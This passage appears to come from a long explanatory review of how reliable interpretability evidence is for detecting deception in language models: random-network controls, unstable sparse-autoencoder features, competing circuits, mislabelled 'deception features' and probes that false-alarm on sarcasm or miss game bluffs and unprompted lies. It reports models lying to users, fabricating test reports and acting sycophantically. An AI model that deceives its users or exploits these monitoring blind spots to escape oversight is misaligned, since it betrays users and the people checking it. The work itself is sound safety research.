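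How much this argument matters in a public dispute depends on what has been claimed. Both groups would accept that patching along the direction changes the model's preferences, so a company that claims only to be able to steer its model can ignore most of the argument. But a company that claims to know why its model lied needs to address it, and should report what happens when it removes the disconnected part and when it patches the whole component.

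### Fitting an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task

Makelov and colleagues' search could choose any straight direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the search has even more freedom.

Researchers sometimes claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test such a claim, they choose a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They change one variable, translate the result back into activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. The share of cases in which it does is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the activation space, but the formal definition of a match between network and algorithm does not require the mapping to be linear.

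Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction on the mapping, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, so passing the test is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output. The result holds because the mapping can be complicated enough to do the computation that the network was supposed to be doing.

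Their experiments go further than the proof, which assumes a network that can do the task. They used the sentences about two names and the Pythia models, a family of open language models. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet flexible mappings also aligned the algorithm with the smaller models, and accuracy reached 100% with randomly initialised models, so networks that had learned nothing appeared to carry out the algorithm perfectly. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

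This doesn't mean that researchers can fit any algorithm to any model in practice. On a different task, one candidate algorithm stayed at about 50% under every type of mapping, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to mappings that were still too small. The proof also shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unfamiliar inputs.

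A developer who wanted to show that its model follows an honest procedure could use this freedom in choosing the mapping, and so could a researcher who wanted to show the opposite. Anyone shown such a result should ask how flexible the mapping was and how well the same kind of mapping fits an untrained copy of the model.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the number of places they tested, so some places passed the statistical test by chance.

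*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) borrows the term "dead salmon" for any explanation that a method produces for a system known to lack the mechanism described. A network with random weights is a good test case because it has learned nothing from training. The paper uses a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model. Its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews included patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A standard statistical correction should remove the correlations. Results well above chance but no better than those from a random network are harder to deal with.

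Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for such cases with sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size;
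- the same, except that it kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for words when they enter and leave the model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word.

Each autoencoder could use 32 features at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each one and had a version of Meta's Llama describe what activated them. They then gave Llama passages with certain words marked and asked it to judge, from the description alone, whether the marked words had activated the feature. If Llama does this well, the feature is supposed to be interpretable.

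In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored somewhat worse. The variance explained was also often similar for trained and random versions. These scores and the variance explained are two of the numbers people most often quote in favour of a dictionary.

The descriptions of the random models' features could still be accurate. In one untrained model, a feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant people, shoes or simulators. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. The feature is real, but it reflects the input text rather than anything the model has learned.

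Heap and colleagues found that one measure did distinguish trained models from random ones: how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different words while still matching their descriptions. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well find more in trained models than in random ones, but that average interpretability scores don't show it.

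### Random autoencoders on a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the experiment by keeping the trained model and making part of the autoencoder random. The researchers mainly used Google's Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, they set every feature's direction at random and kept it fixed. In another, they randomly set the patterns each feature responds to and kept those fixed. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the directions change during training but kept them within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

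The soft-frozen autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 when the researchers used single features to detect concepts such as sentiment. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a causal test of editing facts, which measures whether changing some features can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while leaving its inhabitants speaking French. Causal evidence of this kind is supposed to be better than a correlation.

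These results are striking, but calling the soft-frozen autoencoders "random" overstates how limited they were. A direction that has moved 37 degrees from its random start can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The fully fixed versions are a stricter comparison, and some of their scores were clearly worse. They explained about 60% of the variance, against 85% for a normal autoencoder, and scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing. When the researchers fixed the response patterns, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. In one comparison on detecting concepts, though, completely random directions matched normal ones, scoring 0.70.

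This is probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features offers many chances of a lucky match. To test for sentiment, the researchers pick the feature that best separates positive from negative texts. The editing test allows a similar choice, since it uses training to select which features to swap. In both tests, as in distributed alignment search, the more options there are to search, the less a success shows about the option chosen.

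The paper's tests on artificial data show that a high-scoring dictionary can easily miss rare concepts, which may include deception. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were the most common ones.

### What the critic can conclude, and what would answer the objection

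The dead salmon study showed that a positive result from its analysis of brain scans was not enough evidence on its own. It did not show that brain scanners can't detect anything in living people. A critic can fairly make the same objection to a feature supported only by a high interpretability score, or to a direction supported only by a successful patch, but that would not make the finding false. A method that gives a positive result for a random network may still be right about a trained one, and researchers can check by comparing the results for the two networks.

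*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many of these failures to *non-identifiability*, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. More data of the same kind may not help. Researchers have to narrow the range of explanations they allow, or run experiments for which the explanations predict different results. Four controls follow from this, and each detects different mistakes.

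The most direct check is to run the whole analysis on a random network. Suppose a probe for lying is 90% accurate on a trained model and 80% accurate on an untrained copy. Since the untrained copy cannot lie, most of the probe's success must come from something else, such as a difference in wording between the true and false statements. Only the last 10 points could reflect something the model learned, and that might be grammar rather than lying. Beating a random network is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lying. Partly trained models, or models in which only some layers are random, are stricter comparisons.

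Researchers should also test an explicit rival hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For example, a critic might propose that the feature tracks the word "lie", whether or not anyone is lying. Researchers can test this with deceptive passages that omit the word and honest ones that include it. In the MLP layer, the rival hypothesis was that the patch had activated a dormant pathway, and researchers tested this by removing the disconnected part. An objection such as "It could be something else" is too vague to refute, so it gives researchers nothing to test. Critics have a much weaker case if they keep objecting after researchers have ruled out every rival hypothesis anyone has named.

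Researchers should state how uncertain a finding is. Suppose a trained network scores higher than 20 random ones. If training made no difference, this would still happen about 4.8% of the time (1 in 21), so the result is moderately good evidence that training did make a difference. When several explanations fit equally well, such as competing circuits for one behaviour, researchers should report all of them.

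Finally, researchers can test the explanation on new inputs, to see for example whether a direction trained on the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum works for any other landmark. But a false explanation can pass this test too. The direction in GPT-2's MLP layer kept its effect on new names and sentences, and Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings scored well on examples held back from training. So if a company is accused of relying on an illusion, showing that its result held up on new data may not answer the accusation.

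These controls usually take little compute. Several need no retraining, and some comparisons take no more compute than running the model once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and demanding every control before a researcher may mention an interesting feature would be unreasonable. The exemption should end when somebody uses that feature to argue that a model is or isn't safe to release.

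## Results that change with the run or the method

The simplest way to dispute a feature is to retrain the sparse autoencoder with a different seed (random starting point) and check whether the feature appears again.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the features learned in separate training runs for several models. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only about 30% of the features in one run had a counterpart in the other. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,000 features per autoencoder, 42% did. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

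These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. Each feature has one direction that the autoencoder uses to detect it and another that it adds to its copy of the activation. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both of its directions matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less. A match at this threshold is very unlikely to be luck, because in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions two random directions nearly always lie within a few degrees of a right angle.

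Earlier studies had found less variation between runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose mention studies in which over 90% of GPT-2 features recurred. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and the older training objective, which penalises the total strength of the active features. Paulo and Belrose found that both choices make features more stable, so features became less stable partly because researchers moved to larger dictionaries and newer objectives.

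A feature that fails to recur can still correspond to something real. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. That description predicted the feature's activity well, but the nearest feature in the other run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Like unexplained activity, this incompleteness weakens a report of no deception more than it weakens a finding about one tested direction. The seed affects only the autoencoder, so removing that direction from the model's real activations has the same effect whatever a second dictionary contains.

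### Why the most important features are the least likely to return

In seven of their ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the features ranked most important recurred less reliably than others, the opposite of what one would expect. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Importance here is measured by the flawed ranking based on deleting features from the autoencoder's copy.

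The cause is again the first principal component (PC1), which an autoencoder can rebuild from several features whose other parts cancel. Delisle and Tan call this *tiling*, and the features *tiles*. Suppose that one run produces the tile *d* and another run produces *d*′:

*d* = cos θ · *v* + sin θ · *u*

*d*′ = cos θ · *v* + sin θ · *u*′

Here *v* is PC1, and *u* and *u*′ are directions at right angles to *v* and to each other. The cosine similarity of the two tiles is cos² θ. If each tile lies 45 degrees from PC1, their similarity is 0.5, which is too low to count as a match even if both runs rebuilt PC1 perfectly. The training objective doesn't favour *u* over *u*′, so which one a run uses depends on the seed.

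Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, only about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. Tiles rank highly because deleting one breaks the cancellation, so anyone who looks for important features by deleting them will tend to pick artifacts of the random seed.

When Delisle and Tan trained the autoencoders without PC1 and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Leaving features that lean towards PC1 out of the ranking raised it to 77.5–96% without retraining. But neither correction made the rest of the dictionary much more stable. Across whole dictionaries, 44–68% of features recurred.

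So a critic can fairly cite the figure of 47 out of 50 against a feature that researchers chose by this kind of ranking, from an uncorrected dictionary, in an affected model. The figure is not a general failure rate, because about 90% of the top 50 recurred in the two Gemma models without any correction. With the older training objective, 95–100% recurred in every model where Delisle and Tan tried it.

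### The same region, divided differently

Two runs may also find the same part of activation space but divide it into different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Deleting stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and the model's predictions, much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and word fragments.

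This probably doesn't contradict Delisle and Tan, though it seems to, because Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random samples of features, in which tiles would be rare. Delisle and Tan also found that more important features were slightly more likely to recur across whole dictionaries, with the pattern reversing only at the very top of the ranking.

The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they filled much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can describe the way to the same village without using any of the same directions, if one says it is 3 km northeast and the other says it is 2.1 km north and then 2.1 km east.

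To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features. Of these, 80 could point anywhere in a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring, because many pairs of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

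If a deception feature does not recur, the researchers who found it should check whether the region around it does. They can remove the whole region from the model and see whether the false answers stop. If the false answers stop, the finding still holds, but as a claim about the region rather than the single feature.

Checking whether features recur across runs can also reveal a problem that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, many features still had descriptions that scored well, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models. But few of those features recurred. A feature that recurs is therefore less likely to be an artifact that would appear even in an untrained model, though researchers may still have mislabeled it.

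### Many circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections in a model that work together to produce a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring its *faithfulness*, the share of the model's performance that remains. In 2023, researchers reported that a circuit in GPT-2 kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name in the sentences about Mary and John.

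Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with small changes to the procedure. They varied what replaced the ablated activations, whether they cut whole components or single connections, and whether they did so at every word. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name, to above 100%, meaning it favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

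The result even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the model's preference for the right name is 1 on one sentence and 9 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on the first and 6 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 67%, which average 133%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that each procedure tests the circuit on a different task, where a critic might conclude that the scores are meaningless. If zeros replace the other activations, the circuit has to determine both that a name should come next and which name. If averages over similar sentences replace them, the averages still carry the first piece of information, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues checked this on tiny models compiled from known programs, where the correct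 circuit is known. Three automatic methods had seemed to recover these circuits imperfectly, but all three recovered them perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

A fixed procedure can still give many answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other matched the network perfectly.

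Two algorithms can both fit a network's behavior. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" use different intermediate steps but give the same output for all four possible inputs, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them. In this network, both candidate algorithms also passed a test of their intermediate steps, a test that ought to help tell them apart.

The number of explanations increased with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. These were toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to explain why.

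Researchers can measure how much a circuit in a language model changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, three members of the same team, did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). They resampled the example sentences 100 times, rephrased them, and varied how they estimated and combined the scores. The circuits in GPT-2 and two small Llama models changed substantially under nearly all of these variations. Researchers can reduce this instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for image classifiers that produced circuits overlapping by more than 95% across 40 seeds, even in the least stable categories.

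### From "another answer" to "nothing there"

A critic presented with two different circuits for one behaviour may infer that neither is real. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related inference, that circuits which look different must do different things. Their task showed a model a series of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the series again, and the model had to continue the series. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others.

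In the largest model, two circuits extracted from words of similar frequency shared on average only 38.5% of their connections, and two extracted from words of different frequencies shared 36.6%. Yet connections that the search had selected for only one group of words gave 81–97% as much benefit on the other groups. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Someone who compared only diagrams of the circuits might miss this and think that the model copies rare words in one way and common words in another.

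The tests might have been too weak to detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. The same tests did detect a difference in these models. However, they would have missed very small differences and did not examine individual features inside a component.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar case involving sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Circuits found from two samples of examples shared only 58% of their connections, but the steering directions built from them had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount.

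Some differences between results come from the model itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that researchers get different circuits when they rephrase a prompt because different wordings tend to activate different circuits. If a company used one style of question to find a circuit for lying, and then removed that circuit, the model might still lie when asked in another style.

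Different methods can also find the same mechanism and describe it in different terms, as happened with addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 of the model's neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared single neurons with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. Researchers disagree about which is the better unit of explanation. The transcoders contained features that closely matched the 28 neurons, and ablating those features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

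Two tests of single neurons gave different results on two-word phrases. Single neurons could detect such phrases almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly, it contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. Both results can be true because the first test measures whether the phrase can be detected from the neuron's activation, while the second measures whether the neuron represents that phrase.

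If one team reports a deception feature and another team's probe finds nothing, the disagreement can be tested when the teams expect the model to behave differently. For example, the first team may predict that removing the feature will make the model answer truthfully, while the second predicts that the false answer will remain. Removing the feature would show which team is wrong, and it may be the one the critic prefers. If both teams predict the same behaviour under every test, the difference in their descriptions gives no reason to think that the model isn't deceptive.

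The critic has a better argument against the claim that a particular circuit is *the* reason the model lied. If several incompatible circuits explain the lie equally well, the evidence doesn't support choosing one. The choice can matter because explanations that give the same predictions for every input tested so far may give different predictions for new ones. A company that relies on one of them to predict its model's behavior in unfamiliar situations takes a risk that its tests did not measure.

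When methods contradict each other, it helps to test them on a model whose workings are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose true directions are known by design. On average, the transcoder's directions were 53% more similar to the true ones than the sparse autoencoder's were. That is a reason to give the transcoder more weight on similar questions, but it could still be wrong about deception in an ordinary model.

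### What agreement is worth

Researchers may answer these objections by saying that several methods gave the same result. This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a probe flags 80% of deceptive models and 20% of non-deceptive ones, and a given model has a 10% chance of being deceptive before the test. A positive result raises that chance to about 31%. A second positive result, from another method with the same error rates, raises it to 64% if the two methods make mistakes independently, but leaves it at 31% if they always make the same mistakes. Two methods could share mistakes if, for example, researchers used the same texts to train a probe and choose a steering direction, and the lies in those texts happened to be longer than the honest answers. Both methods could then be responding to length.

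A flaw shared by two autoencoders can be hard to see. Another team matched features between autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models and reported good agreement. Paulo and Belrose later learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the result probably depended on it. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in one type of transcoder, many features stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training. Two dictionaries with the same starting point could therefore agree on directions that neither had learned from the model.

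A transcoder's features can also resemble a model's neurons because researchers set it up that way. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder from random directions, 11% of its features ended up resembling a neuron. When they started it from the neurons' own directions, to improve training, 92% did. The 92% figure is not independent confirmation that neurons are the right units, because the transcoder started from the neurons' directions.

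The problem can persist even when researchers use different kinds of method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have each produced plausible explanations of random networks. A second method is most useful if it would fail under different circumstances from the first. For example, if a critic suspects that a probe is detecting the length of a text, a transcript in which the model contradicts a fact it was given is better evidence than another probe trained on the same texts.

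Behavioural evidence also depends on method. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) took a fixed set of model responses and changed only the settings of the language model that judged them. The share of responses counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. If a developer rejects an internal finding because the score changes with the procedure, it should therefore be asked how many judges it has used in its own reassuring behavioural tests.

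## The label "deception feature"

A critic can object that a feature has the wrong name even if it recurs in every training run and passes every causal test. Somebody has to decide, for example, that feature number 5665 stands for secrecy, and the mathematics includes no check on that decision.

### How a feature gets its name

Language models now write most feature labels, because people can check only a few of a dictionary's labels by hand. The model that writes a label receives only the passages that activate the feature most strongly. The label's score depends on how well a language model can use it to distinguish new passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, as in the tests by Heap and colleagues.

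Suppose a feature is most active on scenes from thrillers in which a criminal gives a false name. "Deception" would be a reasonable label, but so would "text about deception", "role-play" or "villains". The labels agree about those scenes and disagree about other texts. This is where each label implies that the feature should be active:

| Text | "Deception" | "Text about deception" | "Role-play" | "Villains" |
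|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a novel, a con man gives his victim a false name | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A psychologist explains how to spot a liar | no | yes | no | no |
| In a novel, a murderer truthfully confesses | no | no | yes | yes |
| A chatbot plays a friendly innkeeper at the user's request | no | no | yes | no |
| A chatbot tells its user that it ran a test it never ran | yes | no | no | no |

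The usual score can't distinguish between these labels if researchers pick the comparison passages at random. Random passages are mostly about things like football and recipes, and any of the four labels would separate those from thrillers. A label could score 95% and still be wrong about the last row, which matters most for safety and has few confirmed examples.

Researchers have known about this problem since they first reported such features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features that they associated with deception, secrecy and seeking power. When they strengthened the secrecy feature, the model wrote a plan to lie to its user. But they warned against concluding much from the features' existence, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. For example, a model needs a representation of lying to follow the plot of *Othello*.

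A label also depends on what researchers count as deception. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave a small Qwen model a random string of characters and told it to keep the string hidden. When a user then asked for the string, they counted any response that didn't reveal it as deceptive. That standard would cover open refusals, such as a bank clerk declining to read out a customer's PIN.

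Lim and colleagues collected 112 "deception features" by starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", tracing which features those words influenced, and keeping the ones that changed the outcome when steered. Weakening the ten most common features made the model reveal the string in every case where it had previously withheld it. This is good evidence that the features affect whether the model keeps a secret when told to, but hardly evidence about lying. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that "deception feature" has no standard definition and that their selection may reflect human bias. The two features with the most influence on the others already had more accurate labels, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information".

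### Probes that raise the alarm at honest text

Researchers choose a concept before they train a probe, so they don't have to guess a name afterwards, but the probe may still detect something else. Gupta and colleagues tested this on two probes that another team had trained on Llama-3.3-70B. One was trained on facts that the model completed after being told to be either honest or deceptive. The other was trained on scenes in which the model played a character with a reason to lie.

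For the test, Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that led the model to produce false or suspicious-sounding text without trying to fool the user. In a game of "wrong answers only", for example, the model described the Eiffel Tower as a giant trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. In another set, it played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse for late work. Every response was honest in the sense that the user knew what was going on, so every alarm was a false positive.

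The probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses as deceptive when the model was sarcastic, gave wrong answers, made counterfactual statements or recited lines. The false alarm rate was below 36% when the model played an alien or when it paraphrased or translated somebody else's lie. When it played a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, the probe trained on role-play raised a false alarm 96% of the time and the other probe only 4%. The two probes were evidently responding to different things, although researchers would call both of them "deception probes".

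False content can't be the whole explanation, because a translated lie has the same content as a recited one. The instruction to play a part may matter more. The probe stayed below its threshold for the alien, but that result is harder to interpret. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, and a true statement is a weak test of the probe.

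The probes' developers had acknowledged that the probes might respond to the topic of deception. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes under these conditions, so a critic misuses the 87–100% range by quoting it as the false alarm rate of deception probes in general.

Such errors matter more in some settings than in others. Suppose that 1,000 responses include 10 lies and 100 pieces of harmless sarcasm or acting, and that a probe catches all the lies, wrongly flags 90 of the harmless responses, and makes no other mistakes. Only 10 of its 100 alarms are real. In an accounting program where lies are equally common but perhaps one response in 1,000 is sarcastic, about nine in ten alarms would be real. The company operating that program might reasonably keep the probe, but a novelist's writing assistant would be nearly impossible to monitor this way.

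### Lies during which the features are inactive

Labels can also fail in the other direction. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. They gave each model a made-up record of the game so far, told it that it was the secret leader, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only two attempts.

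The researchers then examined the lies with Gemma Scope, Google's set of dictionaries for its Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one relevant feature, number 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering more than 100 features that came up in a search for deception. In a version of the game with snails and slugs, the model was the leader of the slugs but kept claiming to be a snail, whether they turned the features down or up. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least some topics, but none of the features they found by searching for deception controlled this lie.

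The experiment can't distinguish between several possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, the dictionary may have missed the relevant activity, or the model may have several ways of producing the same lie. The labels may also be right about something narrower than their wording suggests. Bluffing is central to a game like this, and few people would call a good player dishonest. A feature that tracks dishonesty towards the user might correctly be inactive when a model bluffs in a game the user set up, but it would then be unreliable as a general lie detector.

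DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a model 149 prompts offering a chance of insider trading and compared all the feature activations when it traded with those when it refused. The two groups separated clearly, but the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places a trade contains more trading language than a refusal, so the separation may have nothing to do with deception.

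"Deception" may be too broad a category for one detector. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They measured the chance that each probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the deeper of two layers in a Mistral model, a simple probe reached 0.84 when the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, such as being human, but only 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous.

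A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, since it means the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive 87% of the time. The original benchmark had found similar scores for other detectors. A probe trained on half of that dataset, using activations after a follow-up question, scored 0.95 on the other half, so those activations did contain some information about these lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the direction separating lies from honest answers in the training data is reversed in this setting. They also concede that differences between their artificial training examples and the test prompts probably contributed. Using sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations didn't help, and training on all three types of lie together never gave the best result.

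The difference between instructed and unprompted lies also matters, because researchers usually study the first kind but worry about the second. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where chance would give 0.011 and identical directions would give 1. Probes trained on unprompted lies recognised instructed ones with 98% accuracy. The best probe trained on instructed lies recognised unprompted ones with 89% accuracy, and this is the case that matters in practice. Probes that had to name the type of lie correctly identified only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of omissions.

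A developer who reports that no deception feature was active should say which kinds of lie would have activated it. To find out, the developer needs examples of those lies, and researchers often get such examples wrong. When Gupta and colleagues checked a published benchmark for deception, they found that 27 of its 150 scenarios had at least one version in which the model wasn't told the fact it was supposed to be hiding. In one of these, a client asks the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation. The judge is told that the client never made the donation, but the model isn't, so the judge would count an innocent answer as a lie.

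### Claims of consciousness and the features that change them

The conclusion of the experiment that Live Science and Futurism covered depends almost entirely on the label "deception feature". In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to "focus on any focus itself" and then asked what, if anything, they were experiencing. Depending on the model, 66–100% of the answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models described an experience. Under other instructions, such as writing a history of Rome, nearly all the models denied having any experience, but Claude 4 Opus often still claimed it.

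For the steering experiment, the researchers chose features of Llama 3.3 70B from Goodfire's dictionary, with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial they picked two to four of these features at random, turned them all down or all up, and asked the model whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of the 50 trials with the features turned down and in 16% of the 50 with them turned up.

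Berg and colleagues argue that this is the opposite of what we'd expect if the claims of experience were role-play, because strengthening role-play should then have produced more of them. Taken at face value, they write, the result implies that the models may be role-playing their *denials*. They don't claim that the models are conscious. The same 100 trials can be described as "a model claims to be conscious when it can't lie" or as "a model claims to be conscious when it stops playing the assistant", and the first description is much more alarming.

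Reporters used different versions of the label. Live Science's headline mentioned lying but not role-play, while The Decoder's, *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced*, mentioned only role-play. Futurism wrote that the team had suppressed a model's "ability to lie or roleplay", which treats two groups of labels as two abilities.

There are at least three serious readings of the result:

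- **Honesty.** The features track lying. The model represents itself as having experiences, training has taught it to deny this, and turning the features down lets the truth out.
- **Character.** The features help to maintain the assistant's character, which denies being conscious. Without them, the model continues the conversation as a person would, and people say that they are conscious. Josh Batson of Anthropic described the general idea to Scientific American: a conversation with Claude is between a human character and an assistant character, and "the simulator writes the assistant character".
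- **Changed belief.** Turning the features down changes what the model represents as true, so that it sincerely gives a new answer. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility, as a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude and performative uncertainty* points out.

Berg and colleagues' best evidence for the honesty reading is a test on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and it scored higher with them turned down in 28 of 29 categories. This is hard to explain if the features concern only the assistant's manner of speaking. However, TruthfulQA measures whether answers are correct, and a model can repeat a misconception without lying. The gap could also arise because turning the features up makes the model worse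 at answering questions in general.

DeLeeuw and colleagues' failed attempt to stop Llama from lying in a game is evidence against the honesty reading. They used the same model and also steered it with Goodfire's tools, and one of their features had the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning that feature all the way down did not make the model admit which side it was on. If turning it down forces the model to be honest about consciousness, we would expect it to force the model to be honest in the game too. However, their trials were informal and few, and a game may involve different activity in the model from a conversation about experience.

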